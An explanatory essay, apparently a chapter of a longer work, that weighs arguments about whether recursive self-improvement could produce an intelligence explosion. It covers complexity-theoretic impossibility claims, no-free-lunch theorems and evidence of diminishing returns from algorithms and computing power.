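Naam assumed that difficulty rises steeply. Six researchers led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij claim to have proved that even the starting point, building human-like or human-level AI by machine learning, is computationally intractable. Their paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), criticises the AI industry's confidence. They do not dispute that thinking is a kind of computation, but they argue that nobody can find the right program in any realistic amount of time, and that whatever engineers build in the next few decades will be "at best decoys".

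The argument starts with an imaginary engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who enjoys ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of a situation s and the behaviour b that a human shows in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her problem, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit K that behaves roughly as people do. Formally, the program A has to satisfy

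P[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

where B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation s, and n is the length of the description of the situation. The first term on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The second is a margin that may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

This is a very weak requirement. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are suitable, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and for n = 100 a program that succeeds 1.01% of the time could qualify. Dr. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program. According to the "Ingenia theorem", even this is intractable.

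The proof works by reduction. It shows that if Dr. Ingenia had a working learning method, she could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. In this problem, she is given random examples, each pairing a string of bits x with a single bit y. She is promised that either some short, fast program predicts y from x every time, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and she must decide which is true. She could run her method on the examples and check whether it produces a program that beats chance. If it does, the first case holds, and if it keeps failing, the second does.

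In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) of the University of Toronto thinks that the proof addresses a different problem from the informal story. Dr. Ingenia's examples come from a distribution called D, which in the story consists of what humans do in various situations, but in the proof can be any distribution that a computer could sample from in polynomial time. The reduction needs this freedom because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on those examples, and that failure would not be evidence that human behaviour is hard to learn.

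Human behaviour is a very special distribution. In a record of people's chess moves, to use Guerzhoy's example, nearly all conceivable strings of symbols never occur because they would break the rules. Guerzhoy reads van Rooij and colleagues as establishing that no method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce. Computer scientists have known that in outline since the 1980s. He compares inferring from this that human behaviour can't be learned to calling one particular 3-SAT-style puzzle intractable because such puzzles are intractable in general.

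He also shows that the proof proves too much, because it applies equally to tasks that machines can already do. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct label for a photograph in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled pictures, yet a neural network learned to classify those pictures well in 2012. The proof would even apply to the trivial task of telling light images from dark ones by their average brightness.

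Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions don't fix the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues say that because her conditions are easier than any real engineer's, the real problem must be at least as hard as hers. Guerzhoy answers that they made the problem easier in some ways, such as by giving her perfect data, but possibly much harder in another, by requiring success on arbitrary patterns.

One could try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. For example, a person can carry out an encryption procedure with pencil and paper, and no learner could work out the procedure from its inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy accepts the example but doubts that it matters, because the task may become easy if the training data include the intermediate steps or a computer program for the same procedure. If someone deliberately removes these from the data, it's no surprise that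 learning fails.

A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions by which a learner prefers some explanations of its data to others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet had a structure well suited to natural images. Nobody has shown whether a suitable bias exists for human behaviour. A summary of the theorem in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, includes the qualification "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but engineers routinely make such assumptions.

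Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about human-like AI. He does not claim that such AI is achievable, since a failed proof of impossibility leaves the question open.

Even a sound version of the theorem would have limited bearing on recursive self-improvement. The theorem is about imitating people from examples of their behaviour, but an AI that improves AI has to be good at research and could be unlike a human in every other respect. Defenders of the theorem can say that today's systems, however impressive, are not human-like. That may be true, but then the theorem would not rule out a machine that isn't human-like designing a better one.

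### Evolution as evidence

The existence of human minds is a natural objection to any claim that intelligence is too hard to design. Evolution produced them by blind trial and error with finite resources, so a directed search should be able to do as well or better.

That reply overlooks a selection effect. Intelligent observers can only exist on planets where evolution produced them, so they will always find that it succeeded on their own planet, however unlikely that was. Even if evolution fails to produce intelligence on almost every planet, a large enough universe will contain a few successes.

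The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* treats AI design as a search for the program that scores highest on some measure of intelligence, and conjectures that search time grows exponentially with the program's length. If so, evolution succeeded only by extraordinary luck, and engineers won't be able to find such a program from scratch. They will have to copy the part of the brain that embodies what evolution found. The writer still takes superintelligence seriously and wants society to prepare for it.

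The timing of evolution offers a test of this idea. When a planet needs several very unlikely steps and all of them happen before its habitable period ends, they tend to be spread fairly evenly over that period. Human intelligence doesn't fit this pattern, since it seems to have risen sharply in the short time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The post explains this by dividing the mind into two parts. A "hard" module appeared once, by luck, in an ape-like ancestor, and ordinary natural selection then quickly improved an "easy" module connected to it. On this view, engineers could keep improving the easy module, so some superhuman intelligence would still be possible, but the hard module would stay as it is.

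Readers of the post raised good objections. One noted that a problem can be hard in general but manageable in practical cases, and the writer conceded that human-level AI might be feasible even if the conjecture is true. Another pointed out that chimpanzees already solve problems and seem to understand other minds, which would put the lucky step earlier than the post suggests.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the selection effect in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) by looking at animals outside the human line of descent. Crows and octopuses are good at solving problems, and their last common ancestors with us were much simpler. Our existence doesn't require crows or octopuses to be clever, so the selection effect can't explain why they are. That much intelligence apparently evolves without unusual luck. Only the last step, from clever animals to people who do science,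 could still be a fluke.

Modern AI makes even that stretch look less difficult. Engineers built today's models without reverse-engineering a brain, and the models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. A defender of the conjecture could reply that the models learned from a vast amount of human writing and so benefited indirectly from evolution's luck. This reply is reasonable, and it would matter if progress stalled once the models had learned what people know. But it no longer supports the prediction that engineers must first reverse-engineer the brain.

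### How much better can algorithms get?

We can also judge the difficulty of the design task by how much improvement people have found so far. If programmers had already discovered nearly the best possible methods for most problems, an AI researcher would have little left to improve on fixed hardware.

For some tasks, programmers already have methods about as fast as theory allows. Any method that sorts a list of n items by comparing them two at a time needs about n log n steps in the worst case, and programmers have had methods that fast for decades. But as Gwern mentions, a program that knows it is sorting whole numbers can avoid this limit by arranging them digit by digit. This takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n, because the program never has to compare the numbers with each other.

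Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), the broadest historical survey, traced 113 families of algorithms through textbooks and research papers. About half of the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved enough to transform what people could use them for. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of the families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware. These findings give some support to both sceptics and proponents of an intelligence explosion. The typical algorithm does run out of room for improvement, but an AI system relies on many algorithms, and a large gain in one important part can outweigh a lack of progress in several others.

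AI systems have begun to make such discoveries themselves. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method and 64 for the school method.

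That sequence is a small example of diminishing returns, with 15 multiplications saved in 1969 and only one more in the next 56 years. AlphaEvolve's practical results were larger. It made a core routine in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini models proposed the changes, so this was recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. But a 1% gain is far too small to speed up the next round noticeably, and the drop from 23% to 1% shows how little a large improvement to one part of a process can speed up the whole.

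Researchers measure progress in AI as a whole by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance. By one widely used estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, halving about every nine months. Taken at face value, this estimate suggests that AI design is one of the fields where algorithms improve very quickly.

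In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Thompson and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from. They removed the period's main inventions from small models one at a time to see how much each had contributed. Together, these inventions accounted for less than a factor of 10. They estimated from the literature that other inventions added less than another factor of 10, for a total below 100.

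Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The biggest change of the period was the move from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, on which today's language models are based. The transformer's advantage is modest in a small model and grows steadily with the amount of computation. When Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this, they could explain an almost 7,000-fold gain at the scale of the largest models, most of it from the switch to transformers.

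This result gives Naam's fixed-computer assumption some support that he didn't have in 2014. If computing power had stayed at its 2012 level, the same inventions would have been worth far less, and researchers might not have noticed how good the best of them were. The result also makes it harder to shorten Hertling's 1.4 years by testing ideas on small models, since a small test can miss an idea whose benefits appear only at large scale. If a saving in computation counts as a gain in ability, an AI confined to a fixed set of machines could still have found gains of several tens of times, well beyond the fourfold ceiling in Naam's model. It would have needed many more chips to get gains in the thousands.

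## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove, and do they rule out general intelligence?

The no-free-lunch theorems prove that no method of learning or search outperforms any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. David Wolpert proved this for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved it in 1997 for search, the task of finding the best of many options. François Chollet and some other sceptics infer from the theorems that no machine can be generally intelligent.

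### A small example

Suppose three points lie in a row and each has the label 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of the outer two and must guess the middle one. The table compares two rules on all eight possible labellings. When the outer labels agree, a learner using the "copy" rule guesses the same label for the middle point, and one using the "contradict" rule guesses the opposite. When the outer labels differ, both guess 0.

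| Labels | Copy | Contradict |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong |
| 001 | right | right |
| 010 | wrong | right |
| 011 | wrong | wrong |
| 100 | right | right |
| 101 | wrong | right |
| 110 | wrong | wrong |
| 111 | right | wrong |
| Total | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Any other rule would also score 50%, because the labellings come in pairs, such as 000 and 010, that differ only at the middle point. The learner sees only the outer points, so its guess is right for one labelling in each pair and wrong for the other.

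Now suppose that the label changes at most once along the row, as it would if the points were temperatures and the label recorded whether water freezes. This excludes 010 and 101. Copying is right for four of the remaining six labellings, or 67%, while contradicting is right for only two, or 33%. The learner can't infer from the outer labels alone that the label changes so rarely, so it has to start with that assumption as its inductive bias.

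The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg and the statistician Peter Grünwald give a similar example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021). Someone tries to predict on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule is perfect in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, makes two mistakes in another three, and is wrong every morning in the last. So all the rules have the same average score and the same spread of good and bad results.

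### The two theorems

For learning, the theorem assumes a finite set of possible inputs, an unknown function that assigns each input its correct output, and a training set of examples. It counts errors only on inputs outside the training set, because otherwise a learner could gain by memorising. It also needs an even-handed way of counting errors, such as one point for every wrong label. If every possible function is equally likely, then for any training set d and any two learning methods A and B,

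E(error | d, A) = E(error | d, B)

where E is the expected value. The proof idea is the same as with the three points. After any amount of training, every way of filling in the unseen outputs is still equally likely, so no guess is better than another.

The search theorem is easiest to picture with face-down cards. Someone wants to find a low number by turning over as few cards as possible, and every possible arrangement of numbers is equally likely. The cards already turned over then carry no information about the others, so it makes no difference which card comes next. In symbols, if Φ is any score that depends on the values found in the first m looks, then

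Σ E(Φ | f, m, A), summed over all functions f, is the same for every search method A.

The theorem counts how many new points a search method checks and ignores computing time. One odd consequence is that, on average across all possible problems, a method that always moves uphill finds low points just as well as one that moves downhill.

Wolpert himself doesn't claim that the world is like this. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the even average as a tool for comparing methods, and denies that the theorems advocate it as a picture of real problems. The more useful result, in his view, is a formula for how well any method does:

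performance of A = Σ P(f) × D(f, A), summed over all functions f

P(f) is the probability of encountering problem f in the world, and D(f, A) describes how method A does on that problem. Since the world affects only P and the choice of method affects only D, performance depends on how well the method suits the problems likely to arise. By this account, decades of work on the travelling-salesman problem have produced methods that suit the kinds of instances researchers care about.

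Wolpert's favourite illustration is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. One scientist sets aside part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and picks whichever does best on the part set aside. A second scientist does the same but picks whichever does worst. The two scientists do equally well on new cases when their results are averaged evenly over all problems. Everyone would prefer the first scientist's approach, but Wolpert argues that this preference rests on an assumption about the world that no one has managed to write down.

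He also argues that one can't dismiss the theorems just by saying that real problems are not evenly distributed, because they might be uneven in a way that hurts one's favourite method. If 010 and 101 were the only labellings that ever occurred, the world would be very regular and copying would fail every time. A defender of general learning methods has to show that these methods exploit the regularities the real world actually has.

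Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this concedes too much to Wolpert. Treating all possible functions as equally likely means assuming that nobody can learn anything, since even after a million examples the best guess about the next case has only a fifty-fifty chance of being right. They ask why the critic should have to justify a different assumption when Wolpert has never justified his own. I think they're right about the burden of proof, but answering the practical question requires looking at real data.

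### From the theorem to "no general intelligence"

Chollet used the theorem in his 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the passage and answers it from the other side of the debate. Chollet's reasoning runs as follows:

1. No problem-solving method can beat random chance across all possible problems.
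2. So intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, and "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence".
3. Observation confirms this, since a Go program is specialised in Go, an octopus in being an octopus and a human in being human.
4. So nobody can make an agent arbitrarily more intelligent just by improving its brain.

The theorem supports only the first step of the argument, that no algorithm beats chance when averaged evenly over all possible problems. The second step does not follow, because an algorithm could still be good at a wide range of the problems that actually arise. The last step also depends on Chollet's view that intelligence is bound to a body and an environment, which has to be assessed separately.

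Yudkowsky makes the difference concrete with coin flips. Suppose one program always predicts heads with a probability of 73%. It does perfectly if the coin really has that bias and badly otherwise. A second program uses Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for example, Laplace's rule predicts heads with a probability of 5/6. Within a few hundred flips it does almost as well as the first program on the 73% coin, and it can also adapt to a coin with any other bias. A person is more general still, because they notice that HTTHTTHTT repeats, whereas Laplace's rule only estimates that about a third of the flips are heads.

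This generality worsens predictions very little. On a standard penalty score, someone who always says fifty-fifty receives 1,000 points over 1,000 flips. Laplace's rule receives about 1,005 if the coin lands heads 500 times, but only about 474 if it lands heads 900 times. The theorem still holds, because the vast majority of possible sequences contain roughly equal numbers of heads and tails, and the rule does slightly worse than fifty-fifty on nearly all of them. But anyone who sometimes meets biased coins should use the rule.

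Yudkowsky also replies that the argument would rule out too much. If the theorem ruled out a machine much more capable than humans across the board, it would also rule out humans being much more capable than chimpanzees. Yet people have walked on the Moon, an environment evolution never prepared them for, and no chimpanzee or octopus could have worked out how to get there. Chollet can answer that humans are still specialised, and Yudkowsky agrees that we would be helpless in a universe without stable regularities. But if a specialised intelligence can manage everything from stone tools to spaceflight, a specialised machine could also be far more capable than us.

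This reply seems to show decisively that the theorem doesn't rule out superhuman AI, though such a machine could still be impossible for some other reason.

### How regular are real problems?

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi and two other machine-learning researchers at New York University look for what connects learning methods to the real world. The paper is about machine learning in general and takes no position on an intelligence explosion. The researchers measure regularity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can produce a million zeros, but a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself.

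Data with patterns are extremely rare among all possible data. At most one string of bits in 512 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string, and fewer than one in 10²⁹ has a program at least 100 bits shorter. An average that weights all possible problems equally is therefore almost entirely an average over problems without patterns.

Goldblum and colleagues used this to prove a no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels in a dataset are random, a program can predict them only by storing them. Suppose there are a million random yes/no labels and the predictor takes 100,000 bits to write down. With very high probability, its penalty will be at most about 10% lower than the penalty for always guessing fifty-fifty, however cleverly someone designed it.

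Real datasets don't behave like that. The researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and various tables of data, and most of the labels shrank far below the size that random labels would need. This rules out a uniform draw for those datasets with extremely high confidence.

The researchers then tested whether the networks' biases suit such data, as Wolpert's formula requires. They took tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged the numbers into small pictures, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. Although the pictures had no meaningful spatial layout, the networks learned well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their error on new cases. In another test, the language model GPT-3 was strongly biased towards number sequences that came from short formulas. The bias was stronger in larger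 versions, and even untrained language models with random settings had it. So a bias towards simple patterns seems to come with the design of these networks and to be useful well outside the fields they were built for.

Wolpert can correctly reply that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about the world, and that methods which share the assumption will do well if it is true. Goldblum and colleagues don't deny this, but they offer evidence that the assumption is true of a wide range of real problems. A better objection is that researchers mostly publish datasets in which they expect to find a pattern, so these datasets make the world look more regular than it is. For instance, no known learning method can find a pattern in well-encrypted messages. But people can't either, so a machine could surpass people without being able to do this.

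### Do abilities trade off against each other?

Kevin Kelly and Erik Hoel make a looser argument that doesn't depend on averaging equally over all possible problems. Kelly compares a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably but none very well. "You cannot optimize every dimension," he writes, so specialised machines will always do each job better than one that does everything. He also asks why human intelligence could not already be at or near the maximum. Hoel extends the theorem into a broader principle that getting better at one skill makes an agent worse at another. He points to savants, who have one extraordinary ability and serious difficulties elsewhere, and to biology, where no organism is the fittest in every environment.

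The blogger Kaura, in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, answers both of them. Kaura takes the risk from AI seriously but isn't sure that disaster is likely, and grants that trade-offs exist. The question is at what point they start to limit intelligence. Many limits on human intelligence come from biology. A bigger brain needs more energy, produces more heat and has to fit through the birth canal, and our neurons are already almost as small as they can be without misfiring at random. A data centre also has to pay for energy and cooling, but it can be as large as its owners can afford.

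Kaura adds that people who are good at one kind of mental task are usually good at others, which is the opposite of what one would expect if every gain in one skill came at the expense of another. Savants are rare exceptions, and some have no obvious deficits. Much of our mental capacity also evolved for social life and reproduction, so a machine built for research could give up many human abilities before it lost any that are useful for research.

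*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which Yann LeCun co-wrote, gives a more exact version of the trade-off. If a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over more and more tasks, the amount for each task shrinks towards zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them.

With equal resources, this is often true. But suppose ten specialists each use 100 units of computing power. A system with 1,000 units can contain all ten and match each in its own field. The forum post *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* makes this argument and adds that extra resources for a single task eventually stop helping, since accuracy at arithmetic, for example, can't exceed 100%. In the discussion, a reader observed that much of a chess program's advantage comes from work done beforehand, such as compiling a table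 of good opening moves. A general system that learns the rules of chess can do the same preparation and then play just as well. It can't prepare for every possible game, but it only needs to prepare for the ones it plays.

The energy argument also assumes that tasks have nothing in common. If they share patterns, as the airline tables and photographs apparently do, what a system learns for one task can help with the next. The history of the field supports this view better than it supports Kelly's maxim. Goldblum and colleagues describe how engineers once used separate hand-built methods for images and text, then a few kinds of neural network, and now often a single kind, the transformer. In 2017 Hoel could reasonably say specialised programs were replacing generalists. He has since said he expects human-level general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

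Kelly and Hoel's argument about cost is stronger. A company that only needs to filter spam will not pay for a machine that can also prove theorems, so small specialised systems may well stay common for everyday jobs. But this doesn't limit how capable the most general systems can become.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

Two prominent AI researchers argued over the same question in December 2025. In The Information Bottleneck podcast's *EP20* (2025), released on 15 December, Yann LeCun rejected the idea that training ever larger language models would lead to superintelligence. He also said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that humans seem general to themselves only because they don't notice the problems they can't solve. His example was chess, at which "we suck"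 because our memory is too small to explore many lines of play.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem implies any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. By "general" he meant that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He found it remarkable that people, who evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

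Goldfeder and colleagues replied to him in February 2026. They wrote that even if the brain could compute anything with unlimited time and memory, real people have neither and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

LeCun's argument about theoretical capacity is the stronger one. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, and that is no evidence of whether it is intelligent. Hassabis is more convincing about what matters in practice, since people have learned to do an enormous range of things, even if that range is a small share of all conceivable problems.

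They disagree much less about the theorem than their tone suggests. Both accept that finite systems have to specialise, and neither infers that machines can't surpass people. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace artificial general intelligence as the field's goal with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do tasks that humans can't. Such a system would be enough for an intelligence explosion if AI research were among the things it learned. LeCun's remark about chess also counts against Kelly's suggestion that humans may be near the maximum, because humans play chess so much worse than machines that there is evidently room to exceed human ability.

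Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. Goldfeder and colleagues call this unachievable with finite resources, and they are right that no finite system could do well in every such environment. But Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight instead of taking the even average on which the no-free-lunch theorems depend, so some agents are more intelligent than others on their scale.

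### Finding a bias that fits the world

Sterkenburg and Grünwald drop the average that weights all situations equally and keep the weaker claim that any method that draws conclusions from data alone fails in some situation where another method succeeds. Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias.

This leaves room for a theory of good learning. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model that describes which patterns to consider. For example, a scientist might ask for the best straight line through some points. Theorists can often prove that with enough data the method will do nearly as well as the best straight line, though it can't guarantee that a straight line describes the world well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that cross-validation is better in this sense than choosing the method with the worst results.

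They also report a result by the philosopher Gordon Belot that bears directly on self-improvement. Belot studied methods for predicting endless sequences of 0s and 1s. He proved that, on several definitions of success, for every method there is another that succeeds wherever the first one does and in further situations as well, so no method is best. These are idealised predictors with unlimited time, so the result doesn't show how hard the better method is to find. It does refute the idea that a learner can improve in some situations only by getting worse in others.

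A system that rewrites itself still needs a bias. In Wolpert's example, a scientist who chooses among several learning methods is still using a single learning method overall. The same holds for an AI that chooses among designs for its successor. Its starting assumptions determine which designs it tries and how it judges them, and if they fit the world badly enough, it may never find better ones.

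The search theorem applies to AI design in the same way. If the quality of a design had no relation to the quality of similar designs, no researcher, human or machine, could do better than trying designs at random. Human researchers have done far better than that, so the space of designs must have some structure that a capable searcher can use.

Choosing between biases can take little data. Suppose an AI tests a single design on 100,000 fresh examples. A standard bound, which Goldblum and colleagues use in a more general form, guarantees with 99% confidence that the design's true error rate is at most about half a percentage point above the measured one. If the AI tests a million designs on the same examples and picks the best, that margin grows only to about one percentage point. Goldblum and colleagues also found that, in practice, choosing among many models this way caused little overfitting,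 meaning that the winner's good results were mostly not due to luck.

The bound covers only the amount of data needed. Building and testing a million designs could take enormous computing power, and the guarantee fails if the problems the successor will face differ from the ones in the test. A self-improving AI would therefore need tests that resemble the work its successor will do. Whether it could produce such tests without new information from outside is a separate question.

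## Why does search bring logarithmic returns, and what follows from them?

A program that plans by search works out what could follow from each option and picks the one with the best outcome. Each further step it looks ahead multiplies the number of possible futures, and so takes several times as much work as the step before. Chess is the standard example.

### The arithmetic of a game tree

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A half-move is a move by one player. A program that looks two half-moves ahead has about 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions to consider, and one that looks d half-moves ahead has about 35^d.

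The program can safely skip most of them. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level and is now examining a different one. As soon as it finds a reply that wins the opponent a rook for nothing, it can drop the new move without checking other replies. Programmers call this alpha–beta pruning. It works best when the program examines the best moves first. The program then needs to look at only about 2 × 35^(d/2) final positions when d is even.

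| Half-moves ahead | Positions without pruning | Positions with ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 billion |
| 16 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 trillion |

With ideal pruning, one more half-move multiplies the work by √35, or about 6. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, examined 200 million positions a second. At that speed, the 12-half-move search in the table takes 18 seconds and the 16-half-move search takes over six hours. A machine a thousand times as fast would finish the longer search in about 22 seconds, so a thousandfold increase in computing power buys roughly four half-moves. In symbols, a program that can examine N positions reaches a depth of about

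d ≈ 2 log N / log 35

In Go, where a player has about 250 legal moves, the same thousandfold increase buys only two and a half half-moves.

Real chess programs also drop moves that merely look bad, at the risk of missing something. If each extra half-move took twice the work instead of six times, a thousandfold increase in computing would let a program search ten half-moves deeper instead of four, though the returns would still be logarithmic.

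### Measurements from five fields

The formula gives the depth of the search, not how well the program plays. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), of MIT and the University of Brasília, measured how much extra computing power has improved performance in practice. Their paper, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, is about the economics of computing, and they take no position in it on an intelligence explosion. For five fields, they collected records of performance and the computing power used, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

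| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Data points | Variation explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Temperature forecast, 3 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85% |

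The chess result agrees with an estimate by Deep Blue's designers, who expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed. There is much less evidence for protein folding and oil. The researchers went through around 200 papers on protein folding but found usable computing figures for only five systems. For oil, they had to leave out three of the four companies they meant to study, and the figure for the fourth, BP, depends on a correction for the easiest wells having already gone.

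Computing power and programming skill also improved together over these decades, so a line fitted to both histories attributes to hardware some of the gains that came from better methods. The five protein-folding systems include both versions of AlphaFold, which owed much of their success to a new method. Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power does cause the gains. They point out that American weather forecasters test whether longer runs improve their forecasts before asking for a bigger computer, and that owners would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on machines that made no difference. These are good reasons to believe that computing power helps, but they don't establish exactly how much of the gain it caused.

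The researchers also fitted a power law, in which performance is proportional to computing power raised to a fixed exponent. It matched the data about as well as a logarithm did, so the data don't show that returns are exactly logarithmic. The exponents were tiny, between 0.02 and 0.11. With an exponent of 0.05, doubling performance takes about a million times as much computing power, so over the range of the data a power law like this looks almost the same as a logarithm.

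The causes also differ. Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes rather than searching a game tree, and halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes about eight times as much computation. The error of the three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. If each tenfold increase in computing power kept removing a third of a degree, nine more increases would bring the error to zero. No forecast will ever be perfect, so returns must eventually become worse than logarithmic.

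### Thorstad's use of the evidence

The philosopher David Thorstad takes these results as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He argues that decades of exponential growth in processing speed and memory, which are one reason people expect explosive growth, have brought at best linear improvement on almost any measure of performance. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, which he thinks few people would believe.

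Suppose that each extra unit of intelligence multiplies the computing power a system needs by ten. Level 1 requires 10 units of computing power, and level 2 requires 100. Further doublings, to levels 4, 8 and 16, require 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ units. Exponential growth in intelligence would therefore require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially. Hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, would require it to grow even faster.

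This is a strong argument against expecting an explosion just because chips keep getting faster. It is weaker against the idea that AI systems will find better ways to use the chips, because his evidence is mostly about what happens when computing power increases. He argues separately that better ideas also become harder to find. He expects critics to object that chess ratings and forecast errors are poor measures of intelligence, and invites them to name a measure that shows steady exponential improvement. He says nobody has offered a plausible one so far.

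### Training and running language models

Thorstad's evidence predates most of today's AI, but language models also show diminishing returns to computing power. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. Loss falls approximately as a power law as the computing power used in training grows. In a scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, which Thorstad cites, the exponent is about 0.05. At that rate, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. Later researchers have questioned the exact form of the law.

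A model's abilities are hard to infer from its loss. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured ability more directly by giving five related models four simple tasks, such as adding a list of numbers. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. The typical list a model could add correctly grew from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. On average, doubling a model's size made the list 1.61 times as long.

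These returns diminish, but they are much better than logarithmic. Each doubling multiplied the length of the list by the same factor, whereas logarithmic returns would have added the same amount each time. However, the larger models did not solve the problems in noticeably fewer steps, so Laber and colleagues conclude that making models bigger made them more capable but not more efficient. The models are small by current standards, and addition is a very different task from research.

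Developers can also give a finished model more computing power while it works on a problem, usually by letting it write a longer chain of reasoning or make several attempts. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares 19 models. Accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power and then levels off. On easy school mathematics it levels off below about 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per question, and on harder tests it keeps rising for longer. Each point on the paper's graphs is a different model, so they don't show how much a single model would gain from more computing power.

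The benefit of extra attempts depends on the task. Suppose a model makes 100 independent attempts at a problem, and a reliable checker picks out any correct answer. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of being right, 100 attempts raise the chance of success to only 1%. If each has a 1% chance, they raise it to 63%. If each has a 90% chance, they can add at most 10 percentage points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, describes the same three situations and concludes that no single rate of return holds for all tasks.

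The pattern continues in AI agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures the performance of four agent systems on four benchmarks as they use from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Their solutions improved throughout this range, but in the later part each tenfold increase in tokens brought a smaller gain than the last.

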